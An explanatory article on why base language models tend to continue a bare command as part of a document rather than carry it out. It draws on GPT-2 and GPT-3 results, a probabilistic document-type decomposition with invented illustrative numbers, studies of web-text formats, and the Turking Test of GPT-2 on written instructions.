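# Why base language models continue a command instead of carrying it out

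## How a base model treats a command

A base language model has been trained to predict how text continues but has had no further training to act as an assistant. OpenAI's January 2022 web page *Aligning language models to follow instructions* includes an example from GPT-3, a base model. Given the command "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences", GPT-3 wrote four more commands of the same kind. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also start as base models and need further training before they reliably respond to the same command with an explanation.

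Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing at all, whether it treated the command as addressed to it, and what later training changes. The second depends on what a model's first training rewards, so this section starts with that training.

### What the training rewards

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues built this vocabulary with a method that gives a frequent string of characters its own token and splits a rare string into smaller ones (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

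Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a very large body of text and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on the first GPT model, write the quantity to maximize as

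$$L(U) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $U$ is the training text, $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens that the model can see, and $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds −0.69 to the sum. If it gave 0.01, the position adds −4.6.

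Every $u$ in the formula is a token, and the formula has no term for who wrote it, whom they wrote it for, or whether the text was useful to its reader. When a user types a command, the command takes the place of $u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}$, the earlier part of some document, and the model's output is the later part.

The formula also determines how often a well-trained base model should comply. Suppose that in the training text, an explanation follows a certain command one time in five. A model that gives the explanation a probability of 0.2 scores −0.50 per case on average. A model that gives it a probability of 0.99, as one would want from an assistant, scores −3.69. These figures are invented, and they treat "an explanation follows" as a single event, whereas real training scores one token at a time. So where most commands in the text go unanswered, pretraining penalizes a model that always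 complies.

To produce text, software samples from the model, which means it draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats. A common variant, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time.

One token in a base model's vocabulary marks the end of a document. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on sequences of 2,048 tokens and packed several short documents into a single sequence, separated by this token so that the model could infer that they were unrelated. A base model can also predict this token right after a command, ending the document without carrying out the command.

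Much of the vocabulary for prompts comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Brown, Mann and colleagues tested the model with few-shot prompts, which show several worked examples of a task (typically 10 to 100) before the case to solve, and with zero-shot prompts, which describe or cue the task without any example. A bare command is a minimal zero-shot prompt, an imperative sentence with no label or surrounding text to show that an answer comes next. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since even a person asked to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" may not know what to put in it. That person at least knows that somebody wants a table, but a base model's training does not give it that starting point.

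### Authors and readers

People wrote the commands in a base model's training text for other people, not for the model. A teacher writes a command for a class, or a forum member writes one for anyone reading the thread. Sometimes the reader's answer appears later in the same document, but often it doesn't. For example, a web page may contain only the teacher's questions because the pupils answer on paper.

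A base model learns to predict all of these people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting how a forum discussion continues requires simulating its participants, including their goals and writing styles. In one of their examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from David, who is secretly after the same job. To complete it well, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants. The model is not Linda or David, and it is not the "I" of a forum post either.

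Every token counts toward the pretraining objective, including the tokens of commands. A base model is therefore trained to write the commands in its training text, whether or not an answer follows. Instruction tuning, which is further training that usually uses pairs of instructions and responses, works differently. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes it as scoring only the response tokens and using special markers to show where the instruction stops and the response starts. Pretraining has no equivalent to that division, only whatever divisions the web pages happen to contain.

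Radford and colleagues said a general language system should model p(output | input, task), and noted that plain language can put the task and the input in one string. A bare command states the task but leaves open whether the task is carried out in the text that follows.

### One command, several documents

That open question has a convenient mathematical form. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a continuation, and $d$ a document type, meaning a kind of text that the prompt could come from, such as an exam sheet or a forum thread. Then

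$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_d p(d \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, d)$$

The first factor is the probability of each document type given the prompt. The second is the probability of the continuation in a document of that type. Summing the left side over every $y$ that carries out the command gives the probability of compliance. Compliance is one kind of continuation among several, and its probability depends on where such commands tend to occur.

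*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same decomposition to explain why few-shot prompts work, with an integral in place of the sum and "concepts" in place of document types. In one example, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. Biographies on the web usually follow a nationality with an occupation, not a second person, so the prompt is an improbable document under any concept. But it is less improbable under "biography" than under other concepts, and each further example widens the gap.

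Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions in an artificial setting, a model can learn a task from examples in its prompt by inferring the concept they share. Each training document comes from one hidden concept, which governs a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits tokens. If the right concept is distinct enough from the others to outweigh how much the prompt differs from the training documents, the weight of every wrong concept shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate, and the model's predictions become optimal. Small networks that the researchers trained on such synthetic data became more accurate with more examples and with longer ones. Removing the concept structure from the data weakened this effect so much that the researchers call the structure crucial.

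None of this establishes that GPT-3 contains a list of document types with a weight for each. The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and the synthetic data are far tidier than web text. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists explaining how a model acquires concepts during pretraining and how a prompt's examples locate the right one as key challenges. It also defines "concept" so broadly that almost any useful hidden information qualifies. The sum over document types is safer than the theory because it assumes less. It is an identity of probability theory that holds for any way of sorting the documents, provided that each document falls under exactly one type. It is a way to reason about a model's output, not a description of the computation inside the model.

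### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses the moon-landing command and considers four document types. All the numbers below are invented. The weights apply after the command has appeared and before any further text.

| Document type | Weight | Chance of compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of prompts | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| Forum post | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| Assignment sheet | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
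| Page with an answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.184, so the model complies about 18% of the time. Almost half of that comes from pages with an answer, which have only a tenth of the weight. On such a page this imaginary model explains the moon landing nine times out of ten, but a user who tries the bare command a few times could easily conclude that it can't.

Adding the cue "Answer:" on the line after the command shifts the weights, because the cue is rare in a list of prompts and common on a page with an answer. If the cue's likelihood is 0.01 in a list of prompts, 0.02 in a forum post, 0.05 on an assignment sheet and 0.50 on a page with an answer, multiplying each old weight by the matching likelihood gives 0.0045, 0.0050, 0.0100 and 0.0500. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0695, gives the new weights. The cue also makes an explanation more likely within every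 type of document, since even in a list of prompts something has to follow the word "Answer".

| Document type | New weight | Chance of compliance after the cue | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of prompts | 0.065 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| Forum post | 0.072 | 0.80 | 0.058 |
| Assignment sheet | 0.144 | 0.60 | 0.086 |
| Page with an answer | 0.719 | 0.95 | 0.683 |

The total chance of compliance is now about 86%. The shift in the weights of the types would have brought it to about 68% by itself, and the higher chances within each type account for the rest. Adding one word and a colon to the prompt caused the whole change, since the model's parameters are the same in both tables.

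The same arithmetic applies to a few-shot prompt, which has more cues. Before the cue, the odds of a page with an answer against a list of prompts were 0.10 to 0.45, or roughly 2 to 9. "Answer:" is fifty times as likely on the page as in the list, so it raises the odds to about 11 to 1. A second, independent cue of the same strength would raise them past 500 to 1. Worked examples in a real prompt aren't independent of one another, and a good part of the proof by Xie and colleagues deals with that dependence, but this multiplication is why a handful of examples can be enough to establish which kind of document the model is continuing.

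### What comes out when the model does not comply

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained GPT-3's response to the moon-landing command by saying that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". The likely continuation differs from one web page to another, and three outcomes are common.

The first kind of continuation is more commands. In the invented example, lists of prompts and assignment sheets have most of the weight, and in both of them another command usually follows the first. Suppose that the next line is a further command in 60% of lists, 40% of assignment sheets, 2% of forum posts and 1% of pages with an answer. The chance of a second command is then about 36%, nearly twice the chance of compliance. Once the model has written the second command, that command becomes part of the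 text the model uses to predict the next line. The weight of the list rises from 45% to 76%, and that of the page with an answer drops from 10% to about 0.3%, so a sample that starts as a list tends to stay one.

A forum post is followed by another person's reply. That reply may contain the explanation, so forum posts contribute a good deal to the 18%. It may also be a joke, a question about the child, or a complaint that someone asked the same thing last week. To a user who expects an assistant, the model then seems to have misunderstood the request, but its reply may be an excellent prediction of what forum members write.

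Unrelated text may appear because the model produces the end-of-text token and the software doesn't stop there, so the next tokens begin a new document on any subject. The model may also continue as if the command were the last line of an article, with a menu or a copyright notice below it. Repetition probably comes partly from induction heads, which Chan and colleagues describe from earlier research. An induction head is a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it then. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a later "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. The same circuit would make a phrase that has already occurred twice more likely to appear a third time, and each repeat adds another match to copy from.

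### Inability, refusal and continuation

When a model is asked to explain the moon landing and doesn't, it may be unable to, it may be refusing, or it may be continuing the prompt as a document in which no explanation comes next. The outputs can look alike to a user, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

The decomposition helps distinguish inability from a low weight on pages with an answer. Inability means that $p(y \mid x, d)$ is low for every good explanation $y$, even when $d$ is a page with an answer, so a cue won't help much. In the invented example, that factor is 0.90, and the problem is its weight of 0.10, which a cue can raise.

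Someone who refuses a command takes it as addressed to them and declines. GPT-3 did neither when it wrote four more commands. A base model can write "I won't do that" if someone in the document seems about to say it, but the refusal then belongs to that character. Refusal as a policy of the model itself has to come from later training. In 2022 OpenAI still listed getting its models to refuse certain instructions reliably as an open research problem, even though those models had already been trained to follow instructions.

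A base model's tendency to continue text can look like inability, as an early GPT-2 result shows. In the LAMBADA test, a model must predict the last word of a passage, which people can do only with at least 50 tokens of context. GPT-2 scored 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of its wrong answers were good continuations of the sentence but could not have been its last word. Nothing in the input indicated that the sentence was about to end. When they added a crude filter that ruled out common function words, accuracy rose to 63.24%, which removed more than a fifth of the errors without changing the model's parameters. Some of the errors that looked like a lack of understanding therefore occurred because GPT-2 was predicting the next word, whether or not it could end the sentence, while the testers wanted the last one.

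OpenAI made a similar argument about commands, based on the size of the later training. InstructGPT, its version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did explain the moon landing. The additional training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. OpenAI thought this left little room to teach new abilities, so the training could be seen as having "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had. This is an inference, not a test, but it is plausible for a task as ordinary as explaining something to a child in two sentences.

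Chan and colleagues use this point to object generally to testing base models for reasoning. If nobody knows whether a model is attempting the task, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model can't do it. They call this the instruction-following confound. A textbook may print a wrong answer on purpose and then explain the mistake, so a base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong option may be about to produce such an explanation. A program that scores only the first letter would not detect this. Even an instruction to answer correctly doesn't rule this out, because the textbook could contain that instruction too.

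They also argue that a correct completion is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems. They gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 matching prompts in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner". The first version implies that Sam made dinner, but the second doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed both versions by copying whichever clause of the "if" sentence had not been repeated, which was right in the first version and wrong in the second.

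That is good evidence that a correct continuation can come from a shallow pattern, but weaker evidence for Chan and colleagues' broader claim that any correct reasoning in a base model is incidental to its objective. They also count the models that departed from the recipe as support, arguing that the departures were mostly garbled versions of it, which makes the claim rather hard to disprove. Moreover, a plausible continuation can also be the correct one. Marks and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 347 × 28?" followed by the start of a worked solution. To predict the rest, a model has to do the multiplication, because the arithmetic in most such documents is right.

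Sampling again is an easy way to test whether a model that failed to carry out a command is able to do so. If each attempt has an 18% chance of producing an explanation, ten independent samples will include at least one about 86% of the time, and even an occasional good explanation shows that the model can produce one. Changing the text around the command is an even easier test.

### Why a base model sometimes complies

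Base models carry out some commands because many documents contain a request followed by its fulfillment. A model that predicts those documents well will fulfill a request when the prompt resembles their first half. Radford and colleagues explain this in terms of the training objective. A training example for translation can be a single string containing an instruction to translate, the English text, and the French text. Supervised training would score the model only on the French text, while pretraining scores it on the whole string. In principle, then, a perfect predictor of such strings is also a perfect translator.

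How often a base model complies with a command depends on how strongly the prompt resembles a document in which requests get answered. The most effective format that Marks and colleagues discuss is a transcript. If the prompt is a dialogue that contains a user's request and ends where an "Assistant" is about to reply, a helpful reply becomes the probable continuation. Earlier researchers strengthened the effect by adding fourteen sample conversations at the start, each with a helpful Assistant. This made a model that had not been trained as an assistant act as a rudimentary one, though it was still predicting the next token of a document.

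## Commands and answers in web text: GPT-2, 2019

A base model complies when its prompt resembles a document in which somebody answers a request, so its compliance depends heavily on how many such documents its training text contains. In 2019 Radford and colleagues bet that the web has plenty. Researchers who wanted one model for many tasks had been assembling a dataset for each task, and the two most ambitious attempts had reached 10 and 17 datasets. Radford and colleagues thought this approach would be very hard to keep scaling up. They speculated that a large enough language model would instead learn tasks from ordinary text in which people happen to perform them, because performing the task helps to predict the text.

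### Demonstrations without instructions

To train GPT-2, OpenAI built WebText, a collection of slightly over 8 million documents totaling 40 GB of text. The documents came from web pages linked by users of the forum site Reddit, where each link had earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's score for approval by other users.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" reproduces several passages from WebText that contain a translation between English and French. In one, a speaker says "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" and "I'm not a fool" follows in brackets. In another, the French inscription on a patented product is followed by its English translation. None of the passages contains a command to translate. Typically, the writer quotes a foreign phrase and translates it for readers who won't understand it.

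GPT-2 learned to translate a little. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, it scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 in the other direction. The best other system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 from French into English. Even GPT-2's weak result surprised Radford and colleagues, who had removed non-English pages from WebText and found only about 10 MB of French in what remained.

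GPT-2's scores don't establish that the accidental translations gave it the ability to translate. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, tested this idea on PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters. They found at least one translated sentence pair in 0.34% of its training passages, and more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. They also trained small versions of PaLM with and without these pairs. At one billion parameters, removing the pairs lowered scores for zero-shot translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian by 7.4 BLEU points. At eight billion, the drop was 2 to 3 points in several conditions. These results support the speculation about GPT-2 for small models, but larger models seem to depend less on ready-made pairs.

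Most of the pairs in PaLM's data followed no fixed pattern, but some had labels such as "French:" or "Français:" in front of them. When Briakou and colleagues gave PaLM an English sentence followed by the English name of the target language, it wrote in the right language 69% of the time. With the language's own name for itself, that rose to 97%, and translation quality rose from 31.1 to 45.0 on chrF, a score for matching strings of characters. After five worked examples, both labels gave 50.3, so PaLM could translate better than its first results with the English label suggested. One possible reason for the gap is that English text can follow "French:" on a web page, whereas "Français:" nearly always introduces French.

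### "TL;DR:" and the summary after it

Internet writers put "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of their own post, and some forums require it. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (2018) uses posts from TIFU, a Reddit forum for stories about embarrassing mistakes, because the forum's rules require every post to end with a TL;DR summary. WebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to, not Reddit's own posts, so GPT-2 probably learned the convention from blogs and other forums.

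Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to get GPT-2 to summarize them. They let the model write 100 tokens and took the first three sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and averaged three versions of that measure.

| Summary | Average ROUGE |
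|---|---|
| GPT-2 after the article and "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| GPT-2 after the article alone | 15.03 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| Best trained summarizer | 32.75 |

Adding "TL;DR:" after the article raised GPT-2's summarization score by 6.4 points, with the same parameters and the same articles. This is good evidence that the cue changed which kind of text GPT-2 produced, by making a summary the likely continuation instead of more of the article. But GPT-2 summarized poorly even with the cue. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random, and Radford and colleagues noticed that it often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

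Instead of commands, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 cues that imitated a place in a document where the desired output comes next. The cue for a summary was "TL;DR:", and the cue for an answer to a question about a document was "A:". For translation, they used a series of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, although a string in the paper's theoretical argument opens with an instruction to translate. Whether "Summarize this article" would have worked as well as "TL;DR:" remained open.

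### Where one command follows another

Commands are common on the web, but on many kinds of page the text after a command is another command. Exam and homework sheets are written this way, and so are lists of writing prompts, where a teacher or blogger publishes a hundred story ideas that each begin with "Write about" or "Describe".

How-to pages contain even more imperatives. A reader carries out "Preheat the oven" in a kitchen, while the text continues with "Grease the tin". Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) chose tutorials as the source for *How2Everything* because they are dense with ordered, imperative steps. They extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 tutorials, and kept only those with 5 to 15 steps. In a ten-step procedure, each of the first nine commands is followed by another command, and none is carried out in the text.

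Guidelines for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online such as labelling sentences, usually consist of one instruction after another ("Read both sentences", "Choose the label that fits best", "Do not use outside knowledge"), perhaps with a few sample answers. The workers' own answers go into a database, so a web crawler that finds the guidelines won't find those answers next to them.

Here is a constructed specimen of the whole group:

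> Year 6 science, sheet 4
>
> 1. Explain in two sentences why the Moon has phases.
> 2. Name the three astronauts of Apollo 11.
> 3. Draw the Sun, the Earth and the Moon at full moon.
>
> Hand in on Friday.

### Where a response follows

Other pages contain both questions and answers. An answer key that repeats the questions is the closest match to what a user of an assistant wants, though many keys give only a number and a letter for each question. On an FAQ page, the same organization writes the questions and the answers. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, one person asks and others reply, but someone may request more detail before anyone answers, and some questions never get an answer.

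On Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, a member posts a premise for a story and other members reply with stories. The same premise could also appear in a list of prompts, followed by another premise instead of a story. A post that ends in a TL;DR is another example of a cue followed by a response, although nobody asked for the summary.

A constructed specimen of this second group could begin with the same command as the worksheet:

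> Sheet 4, model answers
>
> 1. Explain in two sentences why the Moon has phases. The Sun always lights one half of the Moon. As the Moon travels around the Earth, we see more of that half and then less.
> 2. Name the three astronauts of Apollo 11. Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and Michael Collins.

FAQ pages and Stack Exchange mostly contain questions, while worksheets, recipes and guidelines mostly contain imperatives. If this is true of the web in general, an imperative is some evidence that no answer will follow, and a user might be more likely to get an answer with "Why does the Moon have phases?" than with "Explain why the Moon has phases".

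### How common the formats are

The best available figures come from *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers defined 24 page formats, had a large language model label sample pages, and trained a small classifier to imitate those labels on a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens. They also worked out how the mix of formats changes under a popular quality filter from DCLM, a project that builds and compares training datasets.

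| Page format | Share of the crawl | Share after the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| FAQ | 0.4% | 0.9% |

In the unfiltered crawl, tutorials account for three times as much text as question-and-answer forums and FAQ pages combined. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9%.

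According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset paper from Essential AI, DCLM's researchers trained the filter to recognize instruction-formatted data and posts from ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. This explains why the filter roughly triples the share of question-and-answer forums in a base model's training data, even if nobody adds instructions written for an assistant.

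These shares don't measure how often an answer follows a command. Each page gets one label, so a blog post with a quiz at the bottom counts as a blog post. Exam sheets, lists of writing prompts and crowd-worker guidelines have no category of their own. The figures also come from a recent crawl, not from WebText, whose pages Reddit users chose.

*Ask Me Anything* (2022) reports pattern searches in a 2% sample of the Pile, a large public training corpus. Phrases that researchers often put in test prompts, such as "true or false?" or "choose between:", appeared 222 times, while questions beginning with words like "Is" or "Who" appeared about a million times. Base models had therefore seen very little text that looks like those test prompts.

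The same search found about 378,000 yes/no questions, of which roughly 8,000, or around one in fifty, were directly followed by "yes" or "no". This estimate is crude because an answer can open with another word or come a paragraph later, and the pattern for "no", as printed, would also match "not" and "now". Nobody appears to have measured how often web text goes on to carry out a command, or how common each unanswered format is.

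### Extracting pairs from the web

Several groups have tried to collect the answered material directly. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this to improve the reasoning of language models. They trained a simple text classifier on 100,000 exam problems from educational websites and used it to find similar pages in a web crawl. GPT-3.5 then picked out promising websites, a retrained classifier searched again, and GPT-4 checked the websites from the second search. This left 18 million documents.

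A language model read these documents and copied out any question-answer pairs. Only about 30% of the documents contained one, even after two rounds of selecting for them, and the model extracted roughly 5 million pairs. Many of the answers had no explanation, so two language models, Mixtral and Qwen-72B, cleaned up the pairs and wrote the missing reasoning. The final dataset has 10 million pairs. Human annotators checked 50 of them and judged that this step had improved 78% and introduced false content in 10%.

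Training on the pairs raised the base model Mistral-7B's score from 11.2% to 36.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 36.2% to 68.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Its average over seven reasoning tests rose by 14 points, while the larger Yi-34B's average rose by 5.8 points.

Yue and colleagues present this as proof that the web already holds a lot of good instruction data. That seems right for the questions and final answers, but Qwen-72B and Mixtral wrote much of the reasoning, so some of the gain probably comes from those models. The tests also used few-shot prompts, whose worked examples already showed that an answer should come next. The gains are therefore evidence of better problem solving, but they are weak evidence of how the model responds to a bare command.

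In early trials, Yue and colleagues found that training on the raw documents brought only limited gains, which they attributed to the advertisements and page clutter around the pairs. When they trained on the extracted pairs, scoring only the answers worked better than scoring every token, which is what pretraining does. Radford and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2019. In their preliminary experiments with artificial data, language models learned tasks from plain sequences, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

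### Answers without a command

The web also contains a huge number of passages that would make good answers but don't follow a question or command. An encyclopedia article on the Moon's phases is a good response to "Explain why the Moon has phases", but that sentence isn't on the page. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) set out to supply the missing instructions in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*.

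Li and colleagues began with 3,200 pairs of instructions and responses by human writers and trained the base model LLaMA to predict each instruction from its response. Next they took about 502,000 passages from a web crawl, each the text under one heading, and had this model write an instruction for each. A second copy of LLaMA, trained on the same 3,200 pairs to predict the response from the instruction, rated every new pair on a five-point scale. They then trained an improved model on the best pairs, had it rate everything again, and ended up with 41,821 pairs in the top band, about one passage in twelve.

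Training on all 502,000 pairs did not improve instruction following, but training on only the top-rated ones did, and adding more of them improved it further. The top-rated web pairs alone were no better than the human-written ones, but training on both was much better than training on the human-written ones alone. The resulting 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 83.7% of comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. LIMA, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%.

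Li and colleagues also measured Humpback on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The base model scored 54.8% with no examples in the prompt and 63.4% with five, while Humpback scored 59.0% with none. The extra training thus raised the score about half as much as five examples did without any training, which suggests that part of the training's effect was to make an answer the expected continuation.

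Later papers vary this method. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) builds on it directly, and *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) drops the human-written pairs by having a model that writes answers and a model that writes questions train each other. *FineInstructions* (2026) creates instructions for web documents at the scale of pretraining.

### Which page is it?

Web text gives a base model many chances to learn how people answer commands, but this does little to determine how much weight the model gives each document type when a command stands alone. Both specimens above contain the sentence "Explain in two sentences why the Moon has phases". The heading distinguishes the worksheet from the answer key, and a user who types only the command leaves it out.

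Even whole pages can be hard to sort by format. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections and discussion forums into one category because the language models they used were too uncertain about which of the two a page was. Their classifier matched the large model's confident format labels 91.8% of the time when given the page's text and web address, and 88.9% of the time when given only the text. A base model that receives a bare command has neither the address nor the rest of the page.

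A few lines of context can lead a base model to carry out a command instead of continuing it, as users of GPT-3 would soon discover. There is a small example in GPT-2's results on a test of factual knowledge, in which Radford and colleagues put several sample questions with short answers before each new question. GPT-2 got only 4.1% right overall, but one of its most confident answers was to an item phrased as a command, which began "State the process that divides one nucleus". It correctly wrote "mitosis", whereas on an exam sheet another question would probably have come next.

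## The first test of written instructions, 2020

OpenAI had prompted GPT-2 with cues such as "TL;DR:" and "A:", which did not show how the model would respond to instructions in full sentences. *The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, October 2020) tested it on instructions meant for people. The title combines the Turing test with "turkers", the crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Learning from Task Descriptions* (2020) followed a month later with a related benchmark, on which the best model scored 12%.

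Efrat and Levy used the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters. They had requested access to GPT-3 in June and were still waiting, so their results don't cover it.

### Three groups of tasks

The first group came from crowd work. Efrat and Levy adapted the guidelines that turkers had followed to build three well-known datasets:

- **SNLI:** read the caption of a photo, then write one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false.
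- **SQuAD:** read a paragraph from Wikipedia, then write questions that some span of the paragraph answers.
- **NewsQA:** read the highlights of a news story, then write questions about the highlights or the story.

Mechanical Turk workers had used web forms with visual cues, such as a box labelled "Ask a question here". Efrat and Levy replaced these cues with lines of text, such as "Here are the highlights:" and "Write questions about them:". Without these lines, GPT-2's accuracy was 0% on all three tasks.

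The second group had much shorter instructions. GPT-2 had to list all the nouns in a sentence, or only those that met a condition, such as plural nouns that start with a vowel. In the third group, it had to write the nth word or the nth character of a sentence, a task that takes one line of Python.

### Lenient scoring

Efrat and Levy tried to make the test easier for GPT-2. They chose captions, paragraphs and highlights that Mechanical Turk workers had found easy, tested several wordings of each instruction on a small sample, and kept the one that worked best. They also relaxed the scoring in three ways.

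Under the prefix rule, an output counted as correct if it began with a valid answer, whatever came after. GPT-2 rarely produced the end-of-text token, so even a good answer tended to run on into irrelevant text. The introduction rule allowed an opening such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:" before the answer.

For the third relaxation, Efrat and Levy ran each task with both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling and reported the better score for each task. Nucleus sampling draws the next token from the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. Greedy decoding did better on every task except the crowd-work ones, where it scored 0% and sampling did better.

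The scoring criteria were also lenient about content. The three SNLI sentences could be in any order and didn't need labels. For SQuAD, three questions without answers were enough, although the original guidelines encouraged five with answers.

### The scores

| Task | Outputs scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 500 | 0.4% |
| SQuAD | 500 | 0.2% |
| NewsQA | 500 | 4.2% |
| List all nouns | 100 | 9.0% |
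| List nouns that meet a condition | 689 | 3.5% |
| Write the nth word | 832 | 2.0% |
| Write the nth character | 832 | 1.3% |

GPT-2 produced one acceptable output in 500 attempts on SQuAD and two on SNLI, so the added text cues, though necessary for any success, made almost no difference on those tasks. NewsQA was probably easier because any sensible question on the topic was acceptable, whereas a SQuAD question had to have an answer in the paragraph.

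A program that always answered "the" would have scored 6.4% on the word task, and one that always answered "e" would have scored 13.8% on the character task. GPT-2 did far worse than either, which suggests that it often didn't give an answer at all.

Efrat and Levy checked this possibility on the crowd-work tasks by counting outputs that would have been correct for some other caption, paragraph or set of highlights. For example, three sentences about a man walking are wrong for a caption about children playing a video game, but they would fit a caption about a man in a hat. In samples of 50 outputs per task, only 12% passed this much easier test for SNLI, 6% for SQuAD and 22% for NewsQA.

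### What GPT-2 wrote instead

GPT-2's mistakes indicate more clearly than its scores whether it couldn't do a task or never started it. Efrat and Levy looked for patterns in 150 outputs from each crowd-work task.

GPT-2 continued the supplied material in 24% of NewsQA outputs and 17% of SNLI outputs, but in only 3% of SQuAD outputs, where the supplied paragraphs were longer. One NewsQA prompt contained three highlights about an app for dissecting a virtual cadaver. Instead of questions, GPT-2 wrote a sentence that could serve as a fourth highlight: "Scientists say that the new apps offer a new way of studying human anatomy".

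GPT-2 wrote more instructions in 19% of SNLI outputs. The prompt had three bullet points, each with a command to write a caption and an example about two dogs in a field. After a caption about a man playing a racing video game, GPT-2 added another bullet point, "See if your caption reveals what the dog is doing", and another example. The caption did not mention a dog, but another instruction is a reasonable continuation of crowd-work guidelines.

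Document continuation explains both of these errors well, but it only partly explains a third, in which GPT-2 relied on the example in the instructions instead of the new material. This happened in 11% of SNLI outputs and 6% of NewsQA outputs. Given a caption about a woman holding a pink cellphone, GPT-2 repeated the caption and then copied two sample answers, one of them about puppies chasing a stick. Language models often copy earlier text, but a more capable model would have applied the example's pattern to the new caption.

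The SQuAD errors look more like inability. GPT-2 wrote questions in 38% of outputs, but all of them were either general enough to suit any paragraph (23%) or unrelated to the paragraph given (15%). For example, after a paragraph about a collection of silver and gold objects, one question was "Was the passage organized or extensive?"

GPT-2 also violated restrictions. The NewsQA instructions ruled out "why" questions and some "how" questions, yet 49% of outputs contained at least one such question. One set of highlights put the football club Roma in second place, and GPT-2 wrote "Why does Roma sit fourth?" The wrong position is a reading error. The forbidden "why" is harder to classify, because such questions are common in text about the news and one instruction against them may not have outweighed that.

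Efrat and Levy thought instructions had an advantage over worked examples because instructions can include prohibitions, while examples can only hint at what is unwanted. Early models did not handle prohibitions well. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues found that a GPT-3 engine called davinci-instruct scored 24 on ROUGE-L when the instructions included examples of what not to write, and 44 when they did not.

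The two clear cases of continuation cover at most 36% of SNLI outputs, so they leave most of the failures on that task unexplained.

### Repetition

GPT-2's most common error on the word and character tasks was repetition, which occurred in 46% and 59% of outputs respectively. In a made-up example, GPT-2 is told to write the fourth word of "Today was a good day" and might instead repeat the command and the sentence. Efrat and Levy took the amount of "senseless repetitions" as a sign that GPT-2 didn't understand even trivial instructions.

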